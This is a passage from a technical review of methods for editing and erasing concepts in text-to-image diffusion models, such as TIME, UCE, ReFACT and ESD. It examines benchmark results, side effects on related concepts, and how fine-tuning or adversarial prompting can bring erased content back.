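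If the editor of the lime protects the kiwi and the other numbers stay the same, the lime shifts by 87 per cent and the kiwi by only 7. If the wedge of lime has an inner product of 0.5 with the kiwi, it shifts by 68 per cent instead of 73, which is a small loss. But an unprotected avocado, with an inner product of 0.6 with the lime and 0.2 with the kiwi, shifts by 64 per cent instead of 55. This is because protecting the kiwi makes the edit depend more on whatever distinguishes a lime from a kiwi, and the avocado has some of that too.

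Protection therefore depends on the list of what to preserve. When Gandikota and colleagues erased ten artists' styles, they had to protect at least 500 other artists to leave those on neither list almost unaffected. The edited matrix also has 768-dimensional inputs, so it can't satisfy more than 768 independent constraints exactly, and image quality collapsed when the number of erased artists was somewhere between 100 and 500.

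The target v depends on the purpose of the edit. To erase a style, UCE uses the value of a neutral word such as "art". To change the gender balance of a profession, it adds some amount of the "male" and "female" vectors to the profession's own. Because the right amounts are not known in advance, the procedure generates test images, classifies them with CLIP, adjusts the amounts and solves the equation again. Once a profession is within 5 per cent of the desired ratio, the procedure adds it to the protected list.

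Gandikota and colleagues tested this on 35 professions with the score |F − 50| / 50, where F is the percentage of images that show women. A score of 0 means parity, and 1 means every image shows the same gender. The average was 0.67 in the original model, 0.44 with TIME, 0.31 with TIME plus protected concepts, and 0.22 with UCE. The protected concepts thus account for more than half of UCE's advantage over TIME, and UCE's way of setting the strengths accounts for the rest. Some professions still became less balanced, such as counsellors, whose score rose from 0.06 to 0.40.

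### Where the formula stops

The formula describes the output of one matrix. Keys then go through a softmax, and their effect passes through further layers, dozens of denoising steps and guidance, none of which is linear. Moving a value halfway from lime to lemon therefore need not produce a fruit halfway between them. The fruit might look like a lime until the shift passes some threshold, and like a lemon after that. A shift of 55 per cent could then be invisible while one of 73 per cent is enough to change the fruit, and the edit would be cleaner than the inner products suggest.

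Other words in the prompt can also outweigh the edit. After Orgad and colleagues edited professions towards men, prompts for "a female" member of the profession still showed women in 99.7 per cent of images. In the opposite direction, accuracy on prompts that stated the gender fell from 94 to 88.4 per cent. Words that don't state a gender can matter too. In an example from Gandikota and colleagues, changing "person" to "successful person" raised the share of images showing men from 50 to 88 per cent.

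Inner products depend on how the text encoder represents words, which is only loosely related to what an editor means. "The small green citrus fruit in a mojito" might have a small inner product with "a lime", while "an avenue of lime trees" might have a large one. An editor can measure these inner products in seconds before making an edit, and this would be a sensible way to choose which concepts to protect.

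### Editing the text encoder instead

In *ReFACT*, Arad, Orgad and Belinkov (2023) change a fact before it reaches the image network. They edit the second matrix of one feed-forward layer (0.24 per cent of the model's weights) in the CLIP text encoder. They treat this matrix as a memory in which an input u, representing "the President of the United States", retrieves an output representing a particular person.

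The edit needs a new input-output pair. For the input u, ReFACT averages the layer's activations at the last word of the phrase, "States", over several prompts that contain the phrase. To find the output z, ReFACT inserts a trial vector at that position, runs the rest of the encoder, and takes the resulting vector for the token that marks the end of the prompt. It then adjusts z by gradient steps until this final vector is close to the one for "Joe Biden" and far from those for "Donald Trump" and some unrelated captions. (The examples date from 2023.) This search is why ReFACT takes up to two minutes.

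With u and z fixed, the new matrix is

W′ = W + (z − Wu)(C⁻¹u)ᵀ / (uᵀC⁻¹u)

where C records how the layer's inputs vary over Wikipedia text. Any other input x then shifts by (uᵀC⁻¹x) / (uᵀC⁻¹u) of the distance from the old output to the new one. This is TIME's formula with two differences. The edited phrase itself moves the whole way, and C⁻¹ discounts whatever u has in common with ordinary text. Two phrases that are similar only because both are English noun phrases should therefore affect each other less than they would under TIME.

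ReFACT worked on nearly every validation prompt whichever of 11 layers Arad and colleagues edited, even though causal tracing had pointed to a different part of the encoder, its first self-attention layer.

### How the edits did on related and unrelated prompts

Orgad and colleagues wrote 147 test edits for TIME. One changes "a dog" to "a green dog". After this edit, five related prompts, such as "a puppy" and "a chihuahua", should also give green animals, but five others, such as "a cat" and "a wolf", should not. They removed 43 edits because the unedited model often failed to draw the desired result when prompted for it. Their success rates therefore apply to things the model could already draw. Even among the remaining edits, TIME did better where the unedited model was better at drawing the target, with a correlation of 0.73.

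Arad and colleagues added a second dataset, RoAD (Roles and Appearances Dataset), which has 100 entries, and used 90 of them for testing. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?*, count 41 role edits and 49 appearance edits among the 90. A role edit changes who fills a position. For example, "the Prince of Wales" changes from Prince Charles to Prince William, while a prompt for Prince Charles by name should still show Charles. An appearance edit completely changes how a thing looks, such as making apples look like avocados. Each entry again has five related prompts and five whose images should stay the same, such as "Prince Harry".

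In both collections, CLIP measures whether an image is closer to the old description or the new one. These are Arad and colleagues' results on Stable Diffusion 1.4, in per cent.

| Test edits | Method | Efficacy | Generality | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIME's | No edit | 4.3 | 6.2 | 95.7 |
| TIME's | TIME | 83.2 | 64.1 | 76.0 |
| TIME's | ReFACT | 98.2 | 88.0 | 79.2 |
| TIME's | No edit, new fact stated in the prompt | 97.0 | 93.3 | 95.7 |
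| RoAD | No edit | 1.2 | 3.8 | 99.4 |
| RoAD | TIME | 52.2 | 42.7 | 75.4 |
| RoAD | ReFACT | 93.4 | 86.8 | 95.4 |
| RoAD | No edit, new fact stated in the prompt | 98.1 | 96.7 | 99.4 |

TIME's own paper reports 88.1 per cent efficacy, 69.0 per cent generality and 68.3 per cent specificity. The retest used a larger CLIP model as the judge, which may explain the differences. If so, a change of judge alone could produce a gap of five to eight points between two papers.

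ReFACT is clearly better on both collections, although the RoAD comparison puts TIME at a disadvantage because TIME needs a source and a destination that share words, and "apple" and "avocado" share none. For appearance edits, Arad and colleagues had to apply TIME only to the padding at the end of the prompt.

ReFACT's generality on RoAD is impressive, but the related prompts are often easy. Four of the five for the Prince of Wales contain the words "the Prince of Wales", in settings such as a balcony, and only "heir apparent to the British throne" is a real paraphrase. Arad and colleagues do show an edit to "a cat" carrying over to "kitten", and one to "apple" carrying over to "Granny Smith". But they give no separate success rate for such paraphrases, so it's unclear how often edits carry over to them.

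Scoring an edit by a choice between two descriptions also misses some damage. When ReFACT added glasses to a celebrity, it sometimes changed the whole face, so the picture no longer showed the same person. TIME preserved the face better. Editing a different layer helped ReFACT only slightly or not at all.

Prompts can matter even more for edits that aim at a proportion. For each profession, Orgad and colleagues searched for a value of k that brought "a photo of" that professional close to an even gender split. The values ranged from 0.01 for housekeepers to 1,000,000 for clerks. On five other prompts per profession, such as "a CEO laughing", editing reduced the average distance from parity from 0.57 to 0.28, but only 11 per cent of the edited images of construction workers showed women. In the unedited model, "a painting of a baker" showed women in 36 per cent of images and "a baker in the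 workplace" in 76 per cent, so no single adjustment is likely to suit both.

Side effects can also add up over several edits. When Orgad and colleagues made 82 edits at once with TIME, efficacy was 89 per cent and generality 75 per cent, but specificity fell to 47 per cent. By the formula, an unrelated prompt receives 82 small shifts. ReFACT did much better. Its 90 edits, made one after another, worked almost as well as single edits, though one that turned carnations into foxgloves had weakened after 20 edits. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that a later method, EMCID, can make over 1,000 changes to one model.

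Neither method transfers smoothly to other generators. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) describes UCE as applicable to any architecture with linear cross-attention projections. SDXL has these projections, yet He and colleagues often got grey or noisy images when they applied UCE to it, and they left UCE on SDXL out of their comparison. ReFACT needed new settings on SDXL, chosen by hand, and its edits were weaker there.

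### Training an edited model on manga

Owners often fine-tune a generator after editing it, for instance to give it a house style. He et al. tested how this affects the edits. They applied UCE to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the diffusion transformer FLUX.1-schnell, and ReFACT to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL. They then fine-tuned the edited models on data unrelated to the edits.

Their main tuning set was 1,220 captioned pictures in the style of the manga Naruto. On both Stable Diffusion models, they compared full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, with LoRA and DoRA, a LoRA variant that adjusts the scale of the weights separately from their direction. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, they also used DreamBooth, which teaches a model a new subject, such as a particular dog, from three to five pictures.

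He and colleagues conclude that "edits generally fail to persist through fine-tuning", which is a stronger claim than their own results for gender support. They used UCE to balance six professions and measured the distance from parity. The table shows the averages. The column for the unedited model matters because tuning alone may change the gender balance.

| Further training | Unedited model | Edited model | Difference |
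|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.16 |
| DoRA | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| LoRA | 0.77 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| DreamBooth | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.19 |

About three quarters of the edit's average effect remained after full fine-tuning, and after LoRA the edited model was closer to parity than before. He et al. nevertheless report the same average change, 0.115, for full fine-tuning, DoRA and LoRA. They take the absolute difference for each profession before averaging, so an improvement counts the same as a loss. The largest "degradation" they report, for teachers after LoRA, is a move from 0.53 to 0.24, which is towards parity by their definition.

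Some of the changes are probably chance. With the 30 images per profession that He and colleagues describe, a score of 0.55 has a standard error of about 0.15. The difference between two averages over six professions has a standard error of about 0.09, so the rise from 0.55 to 0.61 could easily be noise. They also write that DreamBooth trained only a new token and froze all other weights. If so, a prompt without that token should give the same results as before, and the average change of 0.057 that they found would have to be noise too.

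It is unclear what the scores mean, because He and colleagues also call them gender ratios. If 0.5 stood for parity, the edit would have been very successful and the result for teachers would be a real loss. Even then, by the same comparison with the original model, between 62 and 79 per cent of the edit's effect would remain, depending on the tuning method, so most of it survived under either definition.

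A bigger limitation is that the edit was weak from the start by the stated definition. For the same six professions, Gandikota and colleagues' own results average 0.27 after UCE, about half the 0.55 that He and colleagues began with. A stronger edit might last better or worse.

Most of ReFACT's effect also survived tuning on Stable Diffusion 1.4. For both kinds of edit, efficacy on RoAD was 82 to 84 per cent after LoRA and 75 to 82 per cent after DoRA, compared with the 93.4 per cent that Arad and colleagues had measured without tuning. On SDXL, efficacy after tuning was only 17 to 49 per cent, but the edits were already weak there before tuning, so we can infer little from this about whether edits persist.

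He et al. recommend UCE over ReFACT for edits that need to last, but they tested the two methods on different tasks. They used UCE to balance professions and remove unsafe content, and ReFACT to change roles and appearances. They also found that ReFACT's role and appearance edits were less sensitive to tuning than UCE's gender edits, which is evidence against their recommendation.

They also infer that tuning overrides edits, since edited and unedited models had similar FID scores after tuning. But FID would hardly change whether or not the model kept an edit such as making William the Prince of Wales.

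### How unrelated training can reach an edit

The formula for a single edit suggests two ways in which training on manga could weaken the edit. First, if training changes the text encoder, "lime" gets a new vector. The edited matrix still contains the old correction, but its effect is now scaled by the inner product of the new and old vectors. If that product were 0.8, the lime would shift by 73 per cent instead of 91, even though the edited weights are unchanged.

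Training can also change the edited matrix. For a matrix that multiplies prompt vectors, each gradient step adds terms of the form e·xᵀ, where x is a vector from a training caption and e depends on the error. The effect of each term on "lime" is therefore proportional to c·x. Captions about ninjas should have little effect, while captions about fruit could have a large one. The overlap between the captions and the edited concept would then matter more than the amount of training. One could test this by tuning on two datasets of equal size but different overlap.

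It is unclear which of the two happened in the experiments, because He and colleagues write in one place that LoRA and DoRA trained only the text encoder and in another that these methods left it frozen. If they trained only the text encoder, tuning could not have changed UCE's edited matrices, and if they left it frozen, tuning could not have changed ReFACT's.

### When erased content comes back

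The results for unsafe content look worse. A study by He and colleagues used UCE to erase it from Stable Diffusion 1.4, took 50 prompts from a benchmark of risky prompts, and had people judge one image per prompt. The model's built-in filter replaced some images with black ones, which nobody could judge. The table gives the counts out of 50.

| Further training | Unedited: unsafe | Unedited: black | Edited: unsafe | Edited: black |
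|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 8 | 2 | 7 |
| Full fine-tuning | 8 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| LoRA | 14 | 4 | 11 | 4 |
| DoRA | 6 | 10 | 5 | 0 |

Among the visible images, erasure reduced the number of unsafe ones from 10 to 2, and full fine-tuning raised it to 8, the same as in a tuned model that had never been edited. These counts exclude the images the filter blacked out. If all of those were unsafe, full fine-tuning would leave 8 unsafe images in the edited model and 18 in the unedited one. The counts would be 5 and 16 for DoRA and 15 and 18 for LoRA, so only LoRA would have undone most of the erasure. The filter also blocks harmless images, so the true counts probably lie between the visible counts and these upper limits. Generating the images again with the filter off would show how many are unsafe.

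FLUX produced no black images, so its results are easier to interpret. Erasure cut the number of unsafe images from 11 to 3 out of 50, and tuning then raised it to 7. A tuned model without the edit produced 9. Much of the erased content seems to have returned, though a difference of four images could be chance. He and colleagues do not explain how they adapted UCE to FLUX, which has no separate cross-attention layers.

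In one example, they erased unsafe concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4, trained it with DoRA on the manga pictures, and generated an image from the prompt "a man without clothes sitting on the floor" after every 100 steps. By step 800 the man was bare-chested, and the manga style had appeared at about the same time. They suggest that some neurons serve both the style and nudity, so training the model on the style revives nudity. One prompt isn't enough evidence for this, and the changes to the text encoder or the edited matrix described above could have the same result.

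Other researchers have worked on preventing the problem. He and colleagues cite *Safety Alignment Backfires* by Kim and colleagues (2024), which is about keeping suppressed concepts from re-emerging in fine-tuned text-to-image models.

The simplest precaution for an owner is to keep a list of edited and protected concepts and reapply the edit after tuning, as He and colleagues recommend. With UCE, a simple edit takes less than a minute, but a gender edit takes longer because it needs test images. The owner has to compute the edit from the tuned model's text encoder and matrices, since tuning may have changed both, and then repeat the tests on related and unrelated prompts.

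## Is an erased concept gone, and what else changes?

An edit that erases a concept has to do more than one that corrects a fact. If an edit changes who the model depicts as the Prince of Wales, the editor knows which face to look for. Erasing Van Gogh's style should remove it from every picture the model can produce, whatever the user types, and leave all other styles unchanged. Nobody can check all of this, so how well an erasure method appears to work depends heavily on which prompts the testers tried besides the concept's name.

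### Training a model against its own predictions

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, introduced ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), the starting point for much later work. It needs the name of the concept but no pictures of it:

1. Keep one copy of the generator frozen and train a second copy.
2. Have the second copy partly denoise an image for the prompt c, for example "lime". Call the unfinished image x_t.
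3. Run the frozen copy on x_t twice, with the prompt and without it. This gives two noise predictions, ε*(x_t, c) and ε*(x_t), and their difference d = ε*(x_t, c) − ε*(x_t).
4. Adjust the second copy so that its prediction for "lime" comes closer to ε*(x_t) − η · d.

*FlowErase-RL* (2026), a later paper on erasure, writes the objective as a squared error:

L = E ‖ε_θ(x_t, c) − (ε*(x_t) − η · d)‖²

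The difference d is how the word "lime" changed the original model's prediction, and η sets how strongly the trained model should change it in the opposite direction. Guidance multiplies this change by w, so the original model generated limes from the prediction ε*(x_t) + w · d. If training succeeds perfectly and leaves the prediction for the empty prompt unchanged, the new model uses ε*(x_t) − wη · d. With η = 1, typing "lime" steers the image away from limes as strongly as it used to steer it towards them.

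Gandikota and colleagues derive this objective from a more ambitious one:

P_θ(x) ∝ P*(x) / P*(c | x)^η

Under this formula, every image that looks like a lime becomes less likely, whether or not the prompt contains the word "lime". But the loss trains only the response to the prompt c, so the effect on "the small green citrus fruit in a mojito" depends on whether the changed weights also affect the images generated from that prompt.

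ESD therefore comes in two versions. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt enters. ESD-u trains the U-Net's other layers, which help draw a car even if the prompt doesn't mention one. In the published examples, erasing Van Gogh with ESD-u also removed some of his features from other artists' styles, while ESD-x changed those styles very little. Gandikota and colleagues recommend ESD-x for erasing artists' styles and ESD-u for erasing nudity, which often appears even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

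"Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models" calls the removal permanent, unlike safety filters, which anyone with the model's files can switch off. An edit to the weights is harder to undo, but the weights may still contain the concept. Even retraining on filtered data isn't a reliable standard for complete removal. Stable Diffusion 2.0 was trained for 150,000 GPU-hours on data with explicit pictures filtered out, but it still produced 417 images with exposed body parts from 4,703 risky prompts, compared with 796 for version 1.4.

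ESD's loss also has no term for preserving what the model should keep, whereas UCE uses a list of protected concepts. *CRCE* (2025), which proposes a successor to ESD, describes the missing term as a key limitation.

### Avoiding a concept or losing the ability to draw it

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, distinguish two meanings of erasure. In avoidance, the model can still generate a lime, but the prompt no longer makes it do so. In destruction, the model has become unlikely to produce pictures of limes at all. The prompt may still steer it towards limes, but it generates the nearest thing it can. The usual test, typing "a lime" and looking for limes, can't distinguish these cases. A sensible picture of something else doesn't settle the question either, because the model also produces one when given a string of random letters.

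They applied seven methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and erased ten objects, such as a church, a golf ball and a tench, and three styles (Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol), one at a time. Besides UCE and the two versions of ESD, they used four other methods. RECE repeatedly solves for new cross-attention weights. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model towards the concept, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction. Gradient ascent trains on pictures of the concept with the sign of the usual loss reversed. STEREO searches for prompts that revive the concept and trains against them. The table gives the percentage of images in which a classifier recognised the requested concept.

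| Method | Erased concept | The other 12 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 75.0 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 71.7 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 71.3 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 70.4 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 52.2 |

By the usual test, all seven methods succeed. The second column has no figure for the unedited model, but that model's pictures of the same concepts scored 78.0 per cent elsewhere in the study. If the figures are comparable, UCE lowered the score by a few points and gradient ascent lowered it by about 26.

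With ordinary prompts, gradient ascent removed the concept only slightly more thoroughly than ESD-u, leaving it in 0.6 per cent of images compared with 1.0 per cent, but lost 18 more points on the other concepts. Gradient ascent had a clear advantage only in the harder tests, which used other kinds of input to recover the erased concept. These inputs recovered much of the concept from the gentler methods and usually far less from gradient ascent.

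Lu and colleagues take this pattern as a sign that UCE and ESD avoid the concept while gradient ascent destroys it. That is plausible, but the gradient ascent model also fails on nearly half of its other subjects, so it may fail to bring back a church because it has become worse at generating images in general. They had already kept gradient ascent short to limit such damage. They also ran each method at only one strength, so we can't tell from the table whether a milder gradient ascent would behave like ESD-u.

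Another kind of evidence is what replaces the concept as the erasure gets stronger. Gradient ascent and task vectors tended to settle on one consistent substitute, as expected if the model had moved to the nearest thing it could still draw. ESD gave a variety of pictures, similar to those the model makes without a prompt. But ESD's training target starts from the prediction without a prompt, so this variety may reflect the target more than what knowledge remains in the model. Lu and colleagues also concede that avoidance can sometimes produce a consistent substitute.

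In one test, they blanked out a square in the middle of a picture of the erased concept, a church, and had each edited model fill it in. A classifier then recognised a church in 61.7 to 69.1 per cent of the completed pictures, compared with 77.7 per cent for the unedited model. These percentages can't show how much of the church the edited models drew, because the classifier judged the whole picture and the square covered only about a fifth of it, leaving much of the original church visible.

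CLIP scores for the square alone are more informative. They fell from 29.5 for the unedited model to between 22.7 and 26.9 for the edited ones. ESD-u, from the avoidance group, scored 23.9, and gradient ascent, the clearest example of destruction, scored 24.8, so the avoidance method removed slightly more on this test. Lu and colleagues say the division isn't absolute, and it seems safer to treat it as a description of how a method behaves on particular tests than as a finding about what the weights contain.

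### Tigers, Cézanne and the other half of a pair

Most of the 13 concepts in that study have little in common, so erasing "tench", for example, is unlikely to affect images of churches. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) looks at the concepts most at risk when a related one is erased. Its benchmark, EraseBench, has over 100 concepts in four groups. The first has objects that look alike, so the test for erasing "cat" includes tigers, cheetahs, lynxes and panthers. The second has artists with related styles, such as Van Gogh and Cézanne. The third has related things within a category, such as goldfish and guppies, or lemons and limes. The last has pairs that people often mention together, such as lock and key.

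For each erased concept, the benchmark also includes other names for it that should stop working, such as "kitten" and "tabby". A language model generated many of the concepts, and people discarded those that the unedited generator drew poorly. Amara and colleagues applied five methods to Stable Diffusion and generated ten images for each of more than ten prompts per concept. MACE trains a small LoRA module for every erased concept. Receler inserts small eraser layers, and both it and AdvUnlearn train against prompts designed to bring the concept back. The researchers used CLIP to check whether each image showed what its prompt requested, and the table gives the percentages.

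| Method | Erased object | Its other names | Similar objects | Similar artists | Paired concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5 | 90.2 | 85.0 | 69.0 | 88.5 |
| UCE | 41.8 | 68.3 | 82.7 | 61.0 | 86.1 |
| ESD | 24.5 | 50.5 | 65.9 | 40.3 | 70.6 |
| MACE | 15.6 | 37.7 | 66.4 | 49.2 | 70.7 |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7 | 39.1 | 64.3 | 27.4 | 64.6 |
| Receler | 8.1 | 20.0 | 65.4 | 22.8 | 57.5 |

The first three columns cover the look-alike objects, and the last two cover only the concepts that erasure should have left intact in two of the other groups. Every method except UCE damaged these concepts considerably. Recognition of artists' styles fell most, proportionally. After Receler erased one painter, CLIP recognised a similar painter's style in only 22.8 per cent of images, a third of the original rate. For related concepts in the same category, Receler reduced accuracy from 92.1 to 36.7 per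 cent, AdvUnlearn to 60.1 and MACE to 66.9.

UCE made images of other concepts look worse, although this measure shows little harm. A model trained on people's ratings scored images of the concepts around "cat" 87.7 for freedom from visual flaws before erasure and 72.4 after UCE, about the same as after MACE or AdvUnlearn. Amara and colleagues also showed 11 people from their own institution 50 pairs of images of concepts that should have survived. The participants preferred the unedited model's images to UCE's for overall quality and found fewer distortions in them. A classifier that only identifies the subject would miss this damage, because UCE usually still produced a recognisable tiger, for example, even though the image was often worse.

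Losses were smaller in another check, in which a vision-language model answered questions about each picture. On prompts for surviving concepts, the share of correct answers fell from 77.6 per cent to 74.3 with UCE, 68.6 with AdvUnlearn and 67.9 with MACE. These figures cover only four erasures (goat, goldfish, cat and Van Gogh). Many of the questions also concern other parts of the scene, such as mountains behind a tiger, so most answers can be correct even when the tiger is missing.

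Erasure also looks much less complete in EraseBench than in the previous study. ESD left the target in 24.5 per cent of images, compared with 1.0 to 3.6 per cent in the previous study, and UCE left it in 41.8 per cent, compared with 4.4 per cent. EraseBench's prompts are longer and more varied, it uses a different method (CLIP) to detect the target, and "cat" is a much broader concept than "tench". Any of these differences could explain the gap.

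Some of the scoring depends on debatable choices about what an erasure should cover. For artists, the "other names" are descriptions, such as a Post-Impressionist sunflower field with thick lines and swirling brushstrokes. EraseBench counts it as a failure if that description still produces a Van Gogh after he has been erased. An owner who only wants to stop people from using the painter's name might accept that result, especially since the description could also fit his contemporaries.

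To protect neighbouring concepts, Amara and colleagues erased "cat" while adding tigers, panthers and other similar animals, one after another, to the set of concepts to preserve. The neighbours improved but did not fully recover, and cats gradually reappeared. They show this in example images, without success rates. Erasing the other names together with "cat" looked more promising. The score for freedom from flaws was 78.3 with this grouping, against 71.9 when they erased a single concept and 71.4 when they grouped it with unrelated concepts.

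### Red cars, blue plants and wooden birds

If an owner erases "car" from a model, red cars should disappear too. In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested this with 79 everyday objects from 11 superclasses, such as vehicles and food. They combined each object with sizes, colours and materials to make 64 prompts, from "car" to "small red wooden car", or 5,056 prompts in total. They applied six erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and generated four images per prompt, or 20,224 for each model. They scored the images with CLIP and with three models that answer questions about images, and all four gave similar figures. The table below shows CLIP's percentages. Its last column comes from a separate test of prompts with two objects, which the following paragraphs explain.

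| Method | Erased object and its variants | Everything else | Erased object's attribute on the other object |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.7 | 92.2 | 35.0 |
| RECE | 23.1 | 57.6 | 57.3 |
| AdvUnlearn | 24.7 | 54.9 | 60.0 |
| MACE | 28.7 | 55.5 | 58.9 |
| UCE | 30.0 | 66.9 | 52.1 |
| ESD | 32.8 | 53.9 | 60.9 |
| SPM | 34.4 | 53.3 | 61.1 |

Even the best method left the object recognisable in almost a quarter of images, and the method that least affected other concepts still lost about a quarter of them. Variants further from the target, with several added attributes, remained after erasure more often than the plain object did. Concepts that should have been kept were damaged more the closer they were to the target. In one example, every method removed "a bird", but the models still drew a red bird. In another, erasing "a blue couch" left the models unable to draw a blue chair.

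Erasing a broad category had little effect on its subtypes. When Saha and colleagues erased a superclass and then requested its members, every method left accuracy above 80 per cent for seven of the 11 superclasses. After "vehicle" was erased, accuracy on members such as cars and bicycles was between 91.6 and 95.4 per cent, compared with 95.7 in the unedited model. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to remove a whole category with one word. The test is slightly harsh on the methods, though, because some of the superclasses, such as "indoor" and "outdoor", hardly name anything one could draw. A model's owner can also list the members to be erased. Erasing all 63 variants of an object one after another worked much better than erasing them in a single step.

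The last column of the table concerns attributes that end up on the wrong object. For a prompt such as "an image of a blue couch and a potted plant", the unedited model also made the second object blue in 35.0 per cent of images. After the couch was erased, the rate rose to between 52.1 and 61.1 per cent. In another example, the picture showed a wooden bird after a wooden bench was erased. Attention maps for "wooden" had shifted from the bench to the bird, though such maps are weak evidence of what caused the change.

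The plant may turn blue partly because the couch is missing. The prompt still contains "blue", which also affects the vector for "plant". One could test this by giving the unedited model the same prompt with a meaningless word in place of "couch". If the plant turned blue just as often, the missing couch would be enough to explain the leakage, without assuming that the edit damaged the model's concept of a plant.

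UCE preserved other concepts best in both benchmarks, but the size of its losses differed. It lost about two points on similar objects in EraseBench, whereas in this benchmark it lost 25 points on everything outside the erased object's family, most of which should be easier to preserve. The prompts and scoring details differ, but neither seems an obvious explanation for so large a gap. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the estimate of how much a user would notice.

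### What wider searches found

In *M-ErasureBench*, Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) erased ten simple classes, such as airplanes, from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and used an object detector to look for them in the images. With ordinary prompts, the detector found the object in 96.1 per cent of images before erasure, 26.5 per cent after ESD, 18.5 per cent after UCE and 15.0 per cent after Receler. With inputs other than text, the rate exceeded 90 per cent in the worst case for methods without adversarial training. They conclude that such methods mostly break the link between the text and the image and leave the concept in place, which fits Lu and colleagues' idea of avoidance. UCE removed more than ESD here but less in EraseBench, so the ranking of the two methods depends on the test.

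Another weakness of fixed prompt lists is that they cover only the failures someone thought of. In *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents*, Xue, Chen and colleagues (July 2026) searched for failures with a group of language-model agents that plan tests, run them and use the results to plan the next ones. The researchers erased ten concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ESD, one at a time. The agents' tests brought the erased concept back in 51.1 per cent of images on average, compared with 12.6 per cent for prompts that GPT-5 wrote directly.

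The averages hide large differences between concepts. The agents recovered birds in 92 per cent of images and Van Gogh's style in 90 per cent, but Mickey Mouse in 20 per cent and Superman in 17 per cent. GPT-5's direct prompts never produced Van Gogh's style or Superman. A tester who relied on those prompts would have judged both equally gone, although the agents recovered Van Gogh's style far more often.

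Xue and colleagues also varied the strength of the erasure. After 200 rounds of ESD training, 68 per cent of the agents' test strategies revealed the concept in at least one of ten images, and after 500 rounds 39 per cent did. Part of this drop occurred because strategies that didn't run were counted as finding nothing, and the share that ran without errors fell from 92 to 71 per cent. Among those that ran, the success rate still fell from roughly 74 to 55 per cent, so the extra training did improve the erasure. The comparison doesn't include a score for other concepts, so we don't know how much the stronger erasure affected them.

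The same search succeeded less often against MACE (34 per cent of strategies) than against UCE (57 per cent). After the same ESD training, it also succeeded less often on SDXL (32.5 per cent) than on Stable Diffusion 1.4 (68 per cent). Xue and colleagues suggest that the SDXL model was more thoroughly erased. The agents' tests may also suit SDXL less well, since many of them probably build on work with older models. Even where a search finds nothing, a better one might succeed.

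### How strict is the trade-off?

The studies broadly agree that thoroughly removing one concept harms others. This makes sense because related concepts share features, as cats and tigers share fur, whiskers and much of their facial structure. A model that can draw a tiger and apply "small", "domestic" and "on a sofa" has most of what it needs to draw a cat, so making it unable to draw a cat from any prompt would probably also make it worse at drawing tigers.

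EraseBench shows the trade-off between erasing an object fully and preserving others most clearly for objects that look alike. UCE lost only about two points on the similar objects, but the erased object's other names still produced it in 68.3 per cent of images. The four methods that reduced this figure to about half or less each lost between 18 and 21 points on the similar objects. The trade-off was much milder for pairs such as a lock and a key, which often appear in the same sentence but look nothing alike. With UCE, the erased concept's other names produced it in 31.4 per cent of images, while paired concepts stayed at 86.1, close to the original 88.5. Methods can presumably separate such pairs more easily because they look so different.

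But some methods remove more than others without doing much more harm to neighbouring concepts. Receler left the erased object in 8.1 per cent of images, against 24.5 per cent for ESD, with practically the same harm to similar objects. In the Side Effects benchmark, UCE removed more than ESD and also spared more. An owner can therefore sometimes improve both results by changing the method, and a poor score for neighbouring concepts doesn't prove that the removal was thorough.

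The conflict is more consistent when one method runs at different strengths. *Obliviate* (2026), which erases concepts from autoregressive generators, has a setting for how strongly training pushes the model away from the concept. Raising it generally improved erasure, but also made FID much worse on one model, EMU3-Gen. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) warns that methods that aim only to resist hostile prompts also suppress neighbouring and harmless concepts.

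Part of the conflict is about what the owner wants. Lu and colleagues ask whether erasing Van Gogh should also weaken Edvard Munch's style, and whether the same should hold in reverse. EraseBench treats every neighbouring artist as something to preserve, but the artist who asked for the erasure may also want to stop close imitations under another name. Two owners could therefore reasonably give opposite scores to the same edited model.

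### Do newer methods do better or face easier tests?

Several methods from 2026 are said to remove a concept and leave the rest alone. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) introduces one called CARE and tests it by erasing three cartoon characters (Snoopy, Mickey and SpongeBob), three painters and three celebrities. It checks for damage from erasing the characters using Pikachu, "dog" and "legislator". Removing Snoopy was unlikely to affect "legislator", so that probe is a weak test. "Dog" is a better choice, but three probes are very few compared with EraseBench's groups of neighbours.

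The scores can also miss failures. CARE's evaluation uses the CLIP score to measure removal and FID to measure preservation. A low CLIP score for the prompt "Snoopy" doesn't show whether "Charlie Brown's beagle" still produces him, and FID could easily miss a few badly generated dogs. CARE also doesn't change the weights of the text encoder or the U-Net, so anyone with the files can presumably run the generator without CARE. ESD was meant to remove this weakness.

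*Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) comes closer to the right test because it evaluates related categories directly. Its method, TICoE, uses images as well as text to specify what to erase, which could help it define the concept more precisely. The paper reports that TICoE preserves related categories better than competing methods do. This is encouraging, but the method's developers ran the comparison themselves. *From Concept Erasure to Style Purification* (2026) still cited EraseBench for the view that preserving other concepts is a central challenge for deployment.

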